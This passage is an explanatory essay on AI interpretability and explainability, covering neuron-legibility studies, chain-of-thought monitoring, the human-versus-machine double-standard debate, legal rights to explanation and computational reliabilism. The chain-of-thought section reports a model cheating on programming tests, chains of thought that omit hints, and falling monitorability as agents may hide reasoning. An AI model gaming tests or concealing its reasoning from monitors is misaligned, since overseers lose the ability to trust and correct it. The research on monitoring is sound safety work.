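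Cammarata thinks that most apparently polysemantic neurons have grown outwards from one concept in this way. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A person who saw only the end result would find the combination arbitrary. He blames poor design for much of the remaining polysemanticity in the classifier. Changing the architecture, but not the size or training data, raised the share of easily readable neurons in the last layer from almost none to at least 99%.

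For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and the audit counts these two "poles" separately. It estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity the count includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

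Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model. The rise from 1.7% to 90% is therefore not a like-for-like comparison, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. A fairer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The sampling error of about four percentage points is too small to explain the change. Either better tools or a more generous standard may explain most of it.

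Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. His objection is reasonable because people are good at finding a theme after the fact. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the inputs that most strongly activated random combinations of neurons looked coherent about as often as those for real neurons. "V shape" is a convincing label for the cat-and-car neuron only if it predicts what else the neuron will respond to.

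Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), ran that kind of test on descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and another model used them to predict when the neurons would fire. From a description alone, this second model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is fairly easy, since random text rarely contains what a particular neuron responds to, such as a mention of Colorado. In a harder test, the second model had to predict the neuron's activity word by word. The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the Qwen model perform worse, and then substituted the predicted activity. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could have repaired.

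The remaining 27% is a separate gap, and nobody can infer from it how well the model would work if descriptions replaced all its neurons at once. Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Readers can therefore ignore most of the activity at any moment, but the 7.8% left on was the model's own activity, not a description of it. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

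Researchers outside Goodfire reached a similar view by asking what a neuron does when it fires. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written under an Anthropic fellowship, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that fires for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that selected neurons could generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the job.

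Some of the praise for Cammarata's essay should be given less weight. An OpenAI employee suggested people may remember it as a major moment in scientific history, but The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The later studies do support the essay's more modest claim that neurons are considerably easier to read than most researchers believed in 2023.

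### Does legibility fall as models grow?

Evidence suggests that individual neurons remain readable as models grow, although Schwartz expects the hope of interpreting AI to fade exponentially with size. Cammarata trained versions of the image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. He argues that narrower neurons are easier to recognise, and he reports results similar to Qwen's in models with trillions of parameters.

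But larger models have more neurons to explain. If researchers cannot explain 3% of neurons, a model with a million neurons has 30,000 that nobody understands. Even understanding each neuron on its own would not be enough. Nanda worries, Hindustan Times reports, that a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous only when it fires together with another, such as one for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs. Most pairs presumably do nothing of interest, but researchers cannot find the ones that do by studying neurons one at a time.

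*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* argues that nobody needs to read a model at this level. It compares networks with bridges. An engineer can tell whether a bridge is stable from the forces on its beams, without knowing how the crystals in the steel vibrate, because the small-scale detail affects the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities. If networks have a similar separation of scales, researchers could look for a high-level behaviour such as deception and ignore most of the underlying neurons. The essay offers this as a plausible story, not a prediction. Nobody has shown that networks have this separation, and one small part, such as the John neuron, can serve very different tasks.

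The larger worry in the essay is that very capable AI may arrive before interpretability tools are good enough, even if interpretability is possible in principle. In June 2026, Horvitz and West likewise warned that understanding is falling behind. Their warning is compatible with Cammarata's results, because understanding can improve while models' capabilities improve faster. Researchers read much more of a language model in 2026 than they did in 2023, but over the same period models went from answering questions to carrying out long tasks on their own.

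Schwartz's forecast is therefore wrong about the direction of at least one trend, but it may still be right about the outcome that concerns him. Repeating OpenAI's GPT-4 measurement on models of increasing size, with the best descriptions available each year, would settle the question. If the computing power lost in the descriptions rose steadily with model size, the gap would be widening as he predicted. The share of readable neurons and the number of labelled features can't replace that measurement, because both can rise while the descriptions still leave out what makes the larger model better.

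### Asking models to reason in words

Another approach is to read what the model writes while it works instead of studying its neurons. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio saying in 2024 that he did not expect people ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks. He hoped instead that the process by which AI reaches its answers could break down into parts that people can interpret. A chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, seems to offer something like this.

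A model writes a chain of thought before its answer and uses it to reach that answer, whereas Claude explained its addition after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have helped to produce it. A model produces each word in one pass through its layers, which allows only a limited number of steps in sequence. A long calculation therefore requires carrying intermediate results from one pass to the next, and an ordinary language model does this mainly through the text it writes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that on sufficiently hard tasks a model therefore has to do some of its reasoning in text that people can read.

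A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is useful to people who supervise it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by passing the tests without solving the problem. A second model, acting as a monitor, caught substantially more of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the first model's actions and outputs, because the first model often stated its plan to cheat explicitly in its reasoning.

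A chain of thought can still leave things out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's choice. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought in 25% of those cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Using a hint takes little work, so a model doesn't need to write it down. People therefore can't rely on a chain of thought to be a complete explanation, but the result is weaker evidence about long and difficult plans, which are harder to carry out without writing.

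Some of a language model's reasoning never appears in the text it writes. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude wrote the first word of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". The poem itself doesn't show this planning.

A model that reasons in words also loses information whenever it has to reduce an internal vector to a word before it can continue. A choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 words carries at most about 17 bits of information. A vector of 4,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much, although a model could not use all of that capacity well.

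*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the small model GPT-2 that fed its internal vector straight back in as the next input, instead of choosing a word at each stage of its reasoning. On logic puzzles that required a search through many possible routes, it answered 97% correctly, compared with about 78% for the same model reasoning in words, and it needed fewer than a third as many steps. The researchers found that one vector could keep several routes open, whereas a written sentence usually commits to one. On school mathematics, however, the model scored 34% with vectors and 43% with words. The experiment doesn't show how much a far larger model would gain from reasoning in vectors.

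Demanding that a machine reason in words does not require it to think as people do. The demand looks like the purest case of what Schwartz complains about because it makes the machine work in a human medium for human convenience, but Claude can still add numbers by any method between one word and the next. Only the intermediate results have to be in words, and reading them gives a supervisor a chance to notice a bad plan before the model carries it out. Whether that chance is worth giving up reasoning in vectors depends on how much vectors would help and how informative the words remain.

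Models' written reasoning appears to be getting less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from evidence such as its written reasoning, had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile*, relaying Business Insider, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at about that time that AI agents may now be able to hide their reasoning. Monitoring can still be useful despite this decrease, even if it doesn't catch everything. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* describes as the latest frontier model, so monitorability may have risen or fallen since the September finding. A supervisor who relies on written reasoning has to measure its reliability again for each new model.

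## Whether machines are held to a stricter standard than people

Claude added 36 and 59 by one method and described another, but people misreport their own thinking too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied, when asked, that it could have influenced the choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe the processes behind their choices, so they name a cause that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

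No neurologist can trace how a doctor's neurons produced a diagnosis, yet patients still rely on the doctor. Some philosophers and engineers therefore see a double standard when people accept the doctor but reject a machine because nobody can follow its computation. If people treat the two differently only because the doctor is human, the demand for explanations is an anthropocentric bias.

### Versions of the argument

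In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reconstructs their argument as two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that these systems should be more transparent is mistaken.

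Zerilli and colleagues still want machine decisions to be explained, but in the terms people use to explain one another's decisions. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An engineer might explain a chess computer's move by the design of its program, while an opponent treats the computer as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. Dennett calls the opponent's approach the intentional stance. People take it towards a judge when they say she gave a light sentence because she wanted to rehabilitate the offender and believed he was remorseful. Zerilli and colleagues argue that if this kind of explanation can justify a judge's decision, it should be able to justify a machine's.

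Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, adds that the explanation must match how the system behaves. Suppose a bank says that its program refused a loan because the applicant had too little collateral. That explanation matches the program's behaviour only if similar applicants with more collateral are more likely to get a loan. The proposal therefore demands more than a plausible story. Zerilli is concerned only with whether a decision is justified, so his proposal doesn't cover what a developer needs to know to repair the system.

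In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London instead compares opaque AI systems to medical treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without agreeing on why it helps. London argues that because medicine's causal theories are incomplete or wrong, doctors often have to rely on evidence that a treatment works. A rule that favoured explainable systems over more accurate ones could therefore harm patients.

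London's comparison with aspirin is a good answer to a doctor who refuses on principle to use anything she cannot explain. But drug trials compare patients who receive the drug with patients who don't, so they show what the drug causes. A model trained on hospital records may have learned only correlations, as in the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a lower risk. London accepts much of this, and wants regulators to limit each system to tasks on which researchers have validated it. The comparison is also little help in deciding what a patient may ask when a system denies her a hospital bed, because aspirin doesn't make such decisions.

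Two senior figures at Google questioned the value of explainable AI by comparing machines with people. Peter Norvig, then a research director at the company, said that people make a decision first and produce an explanation when asked, according to Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*. He expected machine learning to work the same way, with one system trained to answer and another trained to explain. Cassie Kozyrkov, then Google's chief decision scientist, argued in *Explainable AI Won't Deliver. Here's Why* (2018) that anyone who refuses to trust a process they don't understand should fire their human staff too.

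In Norvig's own example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that he had too little collateral. Whether a person or a machine made the decision, the applicant cannot tell from that explanation if the real reason was his skin colour, but somebody who examines many of the bank's decisions could find the bias. The unreliability of human explanations is therefore a reason to check people more closely, not to leave machines alone. Institutions already check people when they publish judges' reasons, allow appeals or ask for a second medical opinion, and a consistent standard could be high for both people and machines.

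### Differences that could justify a double standard

In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard for certain situations, such as when a machine malfunctions. They suspect that whenever a technical detail causes the malfunction, people need an explanation of the machine's design, because only that can make the faulty behaviour understandable.

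In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to false sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. From the intentional stance, one could say that the software "believed" the plane was about to stall and "wanted" to prevent it. This description is fair, but an engineer could not have used it to fix the aircraft. She needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor and could act again after the pilots had counteracted it.

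One could object that people apply the same rule to each other. If a pilot has a seizure, investigators stop asking about his reasons and ask about his brain. People would then be holding humans and machines to the same standard, accepting ordinary reasons until something breaks and then examining the underlying mechanism. Even so, this standard would require more knowledge of machines in practice, because a design fault can recur in every copy, whereas one pilot's seizure does not affect other pilots.

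Hill accepts that AI may be as transparent as people are but rejects the inference drawn from this. He argues that what matters is what the hidden processes are likely to produce. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly stable and similar from person to person. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. A person's hidden reasoning will not lead her to turn the universe into paper clips, but some researchers fear that a machine could carry out its instructions in such a strange way. In Hill's less exotic example, AI develops new forms of racial discrimination and new ways to hide them, while human racism continues in predictable forms.

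Hill adds that we shouldn't trust people either if they were as varied and indifferent to human concerns as AI might be. This answers the charge of bias, since the extra demand would apply to anyone with the same dangerous features. But he overstates how safe human opacity is. Judges and doctors have done great harm for reasons they concealed or did not recognise. A fixed credit-scoring model may also be more consistent than a tired loan officer. Hill's argument is strongest for new, capable systems that act in unfamiliar settings, and much weaker for a narrow model whose behaviour people have observed for years.

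A related reply is that people have similar bodies and backgrounds. A patient who has felt pain knows something about what a doctor means by "severe", and can guess which facts a sensible doctor wouldn't ignore. Such guesses can be wrong, but they help people fill in much of what an explanation leaves out. Guesses about a machine can fail badly. Radiologists, for example, would not have expected the race-predicting X-ray network to find race in the images at all.

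People also hold one another to the reasons they give. In *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007), the philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that explaining oneself is partly a way of making a commitment. A manager who says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience can expect questions if she then hires somebody with less. Even if her explanation was wrong about the first decision, it may make her later decisions more predictable, because she now has a reason to live up to it. Generating an explanation for a credit score, however, normally doesn't change the scoring model. The company that uses the model can make a commitment, but can keep it only if it knows enough about the model to tell when the scores violate that commitment.

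*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) describes another difference between machines and people. It argues that automation pushes decisions towards what people can count and away from qualities they cannot, and that machines cannot currently incorporate emotion, morality or value judgments. The claim about morality is hard to apply to language models, which weigh moral considerations in what they write, whatever process produces the text. The point about counting is more convincing. If a parole board starts to rely on a risk score, even an accurate score can come to determine the decision, leaving out mercy and remorse because the data don't measure them.

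The harm and difficulty of an inspection also matter. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive transparency. Machines are currently assumed to have no such right, and they are easier to experiment on. An investigator can run a model a thousand times with one fact changed, while a judge who hears the same case twice will remember it. Asking more of a credit-scoring program than of a loan officer does not wrong the program. But patients or applicants might have a complaint if the demand keeps a good system out of use and they get worse decisions as a result.

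### Do people only think they understand each other?

Psychologists have tested whether the public applies a double standard. In the *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner report three experiments with about 200 American online participants each. Half read about a judge, recruiter or radiologist, and the other half about an algorithm doing the same job. All of them then rated from 1 to 7 how far the decision-maker should have to explain what information it used and how it weighed it.

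Participants demanded explanations more strongly from the algorithm than from the human in all three settings. The average ratings were 5.79 for the algorithm and 5.17 for the judge, 5.66 and 4.73 in recruiting, and 5.77 and 5.43 in radiology. These differences were 0.59, 0.73 and 0.36 standard deviations. People therefore do hold machines to a stricter standard, at least in what they say they want. But they also wanted explanations from humans, whose average ratings were all well above 4, the middle of the scale.

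The main article, *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022), traces part of this difference to an illusion of understanding. Its three experiments, with about 400 participants each, covered the same three fields. They used a standard method for exposing overconfidence, in which people try to explain something in detail and researchers check whether their sense of understanding it drops. Some participants rated their understanding of the decision process straight away, and others only after trying to explain it.

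| Decision-maker | Rated before explaining | Rated after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm, same task | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm, same task | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist reading scans | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm, same task | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

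Before trying to explain, participants rated their understanding of the human 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm, a difference of roughly 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations. Trying to explain lowered the ratings for humans much more than those for algorithms. The gap almost disappeared for the judge but remained at 0.8 points for the recruiter, so not all of the difference was illusory.

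Bonezzi and colleagues think people project their own way of deciding onto other humans. To test this, they told some of 400 new participants that predicting reoffending is easy and that ordinary people are good at it, and told others the opposite. People told it was easy overestimated their understanding of a judge by about half a standard deviation more than people told it was hard, but the message made no significant difference for an algorithm. In another experiment with 400 people, some participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist. These participants did not overestimate their understanding of her any more than their understanding of an algorithm.

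*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports a similar illusion in skin-cancer diagnosis. Its five pre-registered experiments had 2,699 participants in total. A poster about an earlier version of the research (Cadario, 2020) gives the averages for one experiment. Trying to explain the diagnosis lowered participants' rated understanding of a doctor from 5.08 to 4.52, but of an algorithm only from 3.99 to 3.83.

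Cadario and colleagues also found that a brief explanation of the algorithm made people more willing to use it. In the two experiments on the poster, people who saw no explanation preferred the doctor by 0.57 and 1.08 points on a seven-point scale. Among people who saw a simple visual explanation of the diagnosis, the preference was 0.01 and 0.58 points. The researchers then ran Google advertisements for a real skin-cancer app, which were seen 14,013 times. Of the viewers told that the algorithm compares a mole's shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles, 6.36% clicked, compared with 3.29% of those told only that it checks for cancerous moles.

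These results should worry people whether or not they want explanations. The algorithm was no more accurate when the advertisement mentioned shape and colour, and a click doesn't show that anyone had become a better judge of the algorithm. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people can feel they understand an algorithm because they believe an explanation is available, even if they never read it, and that this feeling can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A company could therefore satisfy the public's wish for explanations without telling anyone anything useful.

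The experiments are good evidence of a bias close to the one Schwartz alleges. People think they understand human decisions better than they do, partly because the decision-maker resembles them. But a drop in a participant's rating of her own understanding doesn't measure how much she understood, and nobody compared participants' explanations with how judges decide. The instructions also asked participants to describe the process in detail. A participant who first claimed to understand a judge may have meant only that she could guess which facts would count. Assuming that the judge thinks as she does can be a sensible way to make such guesses, since another person is more like her than an algorithm is.

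These experiments also can't show whether machines *should* meet a higher standard. A belief that arises from a bias can still be correct, and the participants' overconfidence about judges has no bearing on whether software faults recur in every copy. Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that demanding more transparency from algorithms that are more accurate than people may be impractical and perhaps harmful. Emma Young, a writer for the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, replies that "yet more accurate" is an important qualifier, and that clear evidence of greater accuracy in hiring, healthcare and punishment would do more to persuade a sceptical public.

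### When an explanation costs accuracy

People seem to want AI they can understand even when they assume it is accurate, which may mean that they don't want explanations only out of habit. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain. In samples chosen to represent each country's population, participants were told to assume that the AI performed accurately. Americans still rated the importance of understandable AI at 3.70 out of 5 on average, and Britons rated it at 3.68. In an earlier study of 170 Americans, the median rating was 5 for parole decisions and 2 for organising photographs.

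Another study asked 84 people to consider situations that varied in stakes and scarcity, such as an AI allocating vaccines when the flu was mild or deadly and supplies were plentiful or short. Higher stakes raised the importance people placed on an explanation by 0.33 standard deviations, and scarcity raised it by 0.19. Higher accuracy made little difference. When 261 people rated models that were between 60% and 90% accurate, they wanted explanations slightly less from the more accurate models, but the average rating never fell below 3.72.

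But when participants had to trade explainability against accuracy, they favoured accuracy on average. Nussberger and colleagues tested this in a study of 112 people and a representative study of 1,344, using a slider that ran from a completely accurate but unexplainable AI to a completely explainable but inaccurate one. The preference for accuracy was slightly stronger when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions in which people had most wanted explanations. In the larger study, though, these differences were only 0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations, too small to matter much in practice.

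The overall preference for accuracy was also modest. Judging from the reported test statistics, the average answer in the larger study was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so opinions varied widely. The slider may also have favoured accuracy, because hardly anyone would want a completely inaccurate system, however well they understood it. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes could have made it sound more attractive.

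Nussberger and colleagues connect this preference with what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls "intellectual debt", which people incur when they accept answers without understanding them. A drug with an unknown mechanism can be safe alone but dangerous in combination with another. Similarly, if a hospital used one AI system to diagnose patients and a second to decide which of them get a scarce treatment, the two could interact in ways nobody foresaw. London's examples of aspirin and lithium don't cover this risk. The participants may not have considered it either, since each slider question was about a single system.

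The studies show that the public's demand for explanations isn't absolute. Participants wanted a correct decision and a reason for it, and tended to accept less explanation when told they could not have both. Most probably did not see this as a choice between human and machine ways of understanding. But the studies measured opinions about imagined cases, before anyone knew the outcome. A person who has just lost a job or a loan may care much more about the reason.

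### Reasons a person can dispute

In 2013, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. As Bonezzi and colleagues recount, a court sentenced him to six years, partly because an algorithm rated him likely to reoffend. The program was COMPAS, whose predictions Rudin and her colleagues later roughly matched with three rules. Loomis appealed, arguing that the program's proprietary design kept him from learning how it had assessed him, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected the appeal in 2016. No advance in interpreting neural networks would have solved his problem, because the obstacle was secrecy.

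In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh explains what is wrong with leaving someone in this position. She bases the right to an explanation on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", a person's ability to look after her own interests when an institution has power over her. Before a decision, she needs to know the rules so that she can plan. An applicant who knows that a bank counts late payments against her can pay on time. After the decision, she needs to know how the rules led to the result so that she can point out a mistake or argue that the rules are unfair.

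Vredenburgh's argument applies to human and machine decisions alike. A welfare office that refuses a claim without giving reasons leaves the claimant equally helpless whether a clerk or a machine made the decision. The right to an explanation that Vredenburgh defends is therefore compatible with holding both to one high standard, so the double-standard argument has little force against it. Evidence that clerks give poor reasons would show that welfare offices already fail their claimants.

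Such a right doesn't require anyone to understand a network's weights. A claimant needs to know which facts about her the office used, which of them made a difference, and why the office thinks they should count. But the explanation must be faithful on those points. If a bank cites a lack of collateral when the program actually reacted to her postcode, she may spend a year saving and be refused again. *Transparency As Design Publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2019) similarly warns that post-hoc explanations can mislead the public about what a model's design treats as important. It proposes that designers state what goals a system serves and provide a measure of how well it serves them.

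In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the technology law scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubt that explanations are the right remedy for people harmed by automated decisions. They argue that these people mostly want something done about the decision, and that audits may protect them better. Norvig's loan example supports this, since one applicant cannot detect a pattern of discrimination from a single case. But audits can miss mistakes that individual explanations would reveal. An auditor who studies thousands of cases may not notice that one file contains a stranger's debts, while the applicant would recognise the error at once if shown the entry.

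Officials can also falsely blame complexity for their decisions. Nussberger and colleagues mention a Covid-19 vaccine allocation that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. Those responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. A duty to give reasons would have made that excuse harder to use, whether or not machine learning was involved.

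None of this settles what to do when only a less accurate system can give a faithful explanation. A patient with a suspicious mole gains little from being able to contest a wrong diagnosis if a more accurate system would have given her a correct one. An explanation matters more to a prisoner seeking parole, because the board is judging him, the right decision depends partly on what he deserves, and he may know things about his case that the records leave out. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest for decisions like parole.

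### What the law requires

The regulation that implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders who refuse credit to give the specific, principal reasons, whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders usually list up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high for the applicant's credit limits.

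The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, does have a double standard. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, including when a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly consented, but in those two cases the organisation must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These provisions don't require a loan officer who refuses someone on a hunch to give such information.

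Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Its preamble mentions such a right, but the preamble is not binding, and the articles don't use those words. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer not creditworthy enough.

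The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data to reach the result. It said that a complex formula or a detailed description of every computational step would not suffice, since neither would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that a company might instead explain how far a change in the data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the competing interests. A defendant in Loomis's position in the EU would therefore have a better chance of finding out how a program had assessed him.

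This ruling, much like Vredenburgh's argument, requires an explanation that is both faithful and readable. Similarly, an essay in Verfassungsblog's debate *The Rule of Law versus the Rule of the Algorithm* recommends that public authorities keep the standard that already applies to human officials, so that they remain responsible for their decisions and have to answer questions about them in ordinary language. On this view, mathematical transparency would not give citizens the explanation that administrative law exists to provide.

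Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the right to many decisions in which a person has the final say. It applies when an organisation makes a decision using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit and welfare. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

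People may have to wait to use Article 86, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, moved the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a court might find that it already applies. But it covers only systems from the same list, so December 2027 is the safer date to expect organisations to comply.

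## Checking a system without understanding it

London would accept opaque medical AI on evidence that it works, as people accept aspirin. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this a consistency argument because it applies the same standards of evidence to machine-learning models as to other medical interventions. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a favourable example. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predictions, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction are very accurate. People can have this evidence without following the computation, and Beisbart thinks it fair to say that it justifies believing the next prediction, or at least believing that it is an excellent approximation.

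### Computational reliabilism

The most developed version of this idea is computational reliabilism. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) proposed it as an answer to Humphreys's point that nobody can survey every step of a computer simulation. It adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but only a good machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely. In Durán and Formanek's version, a person is justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results if the belief comes from a reliable simulation and the person has evidence that it is reliable, even without knowing how it works.

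Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a system is reliable. The first is verification and validation, in which programmers check that the software solves its equations correctly, then compare its results with measurements. Robustness analysis compares differently built models, because a result that appears in all of them is less likely to be an accident of one design. A history of successes and failures shows which methods have lasted. The fourth source is expert judgment, which they consider weak on its own because one expert's opinion can be idiosyncratic.

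In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) extend the theory to medicine. They imagine a black box that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that doctors are justified in believing its results if it is reliable in this sense. But they deny that a justified belief is enough to justify a treatment. Suppose a reliable system calculates that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The prediction doesn't determine whether the risk of waiting outweighs the risk of side effects.

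A high score is not enough to show that a system is reliable either. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals using about 1,850 identity photographs. It had an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not mere memorisation. Durán still thinks the network gives nobody a reason to believe that a person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that a face doesn't show. He therefore judges reliability by technical performance, by how well the system incorporates accepted scientific knowledge, and by whether it survives scrutiny by other researchers and the public.

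Durán uses this case to argue against transparency, on the grounds that someone could trace every facial feature behind a verdict and still have no reason to accept it. But in *Criminal Machine Learning*, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West pointed out that the non-criminals in the published examples seemed to be smiling slightly and the criminals did not, so the network may have been detecting smiles. Anyone who learned that it relied on the shape of the mouth would have had a good reason to ask why mouths differed between the two sets of photographs. Testing the network on photographs taken under identical conditions could also have exposed this fault.

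### What critics of reliabilism answer

A reliable system can become unreliable when circumstances change. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a system that learns to diagnose severe cancer more readily in patients who live near a toxic factory. This is correct until the factory closes, after which the system recommends unnecessary operations. Nobody notices, because patients who had harmless tumours removed appear to have been cured. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials could reveal the overtreatment. They add that, unlike aspirin, many algorithms change how they work as they receive new data.

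A system's reliability can also vary from place to place. Durán reports that the recommendations of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for cancer treatment, often failed to match local doctors' judgments in South Korea and Denmark. Recent reliabilists try to allow for such failures. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes stress tests and public and expert debate among the indicators of reliability, so that people can contest and correct claims that a system is reliable. This makes the theory more credible but harder to apply, since Durán admits that he has no full account of how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises a related problem. When a doctor and a system disagree, reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, but in many high-stakes settings nobody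 knows which that is.

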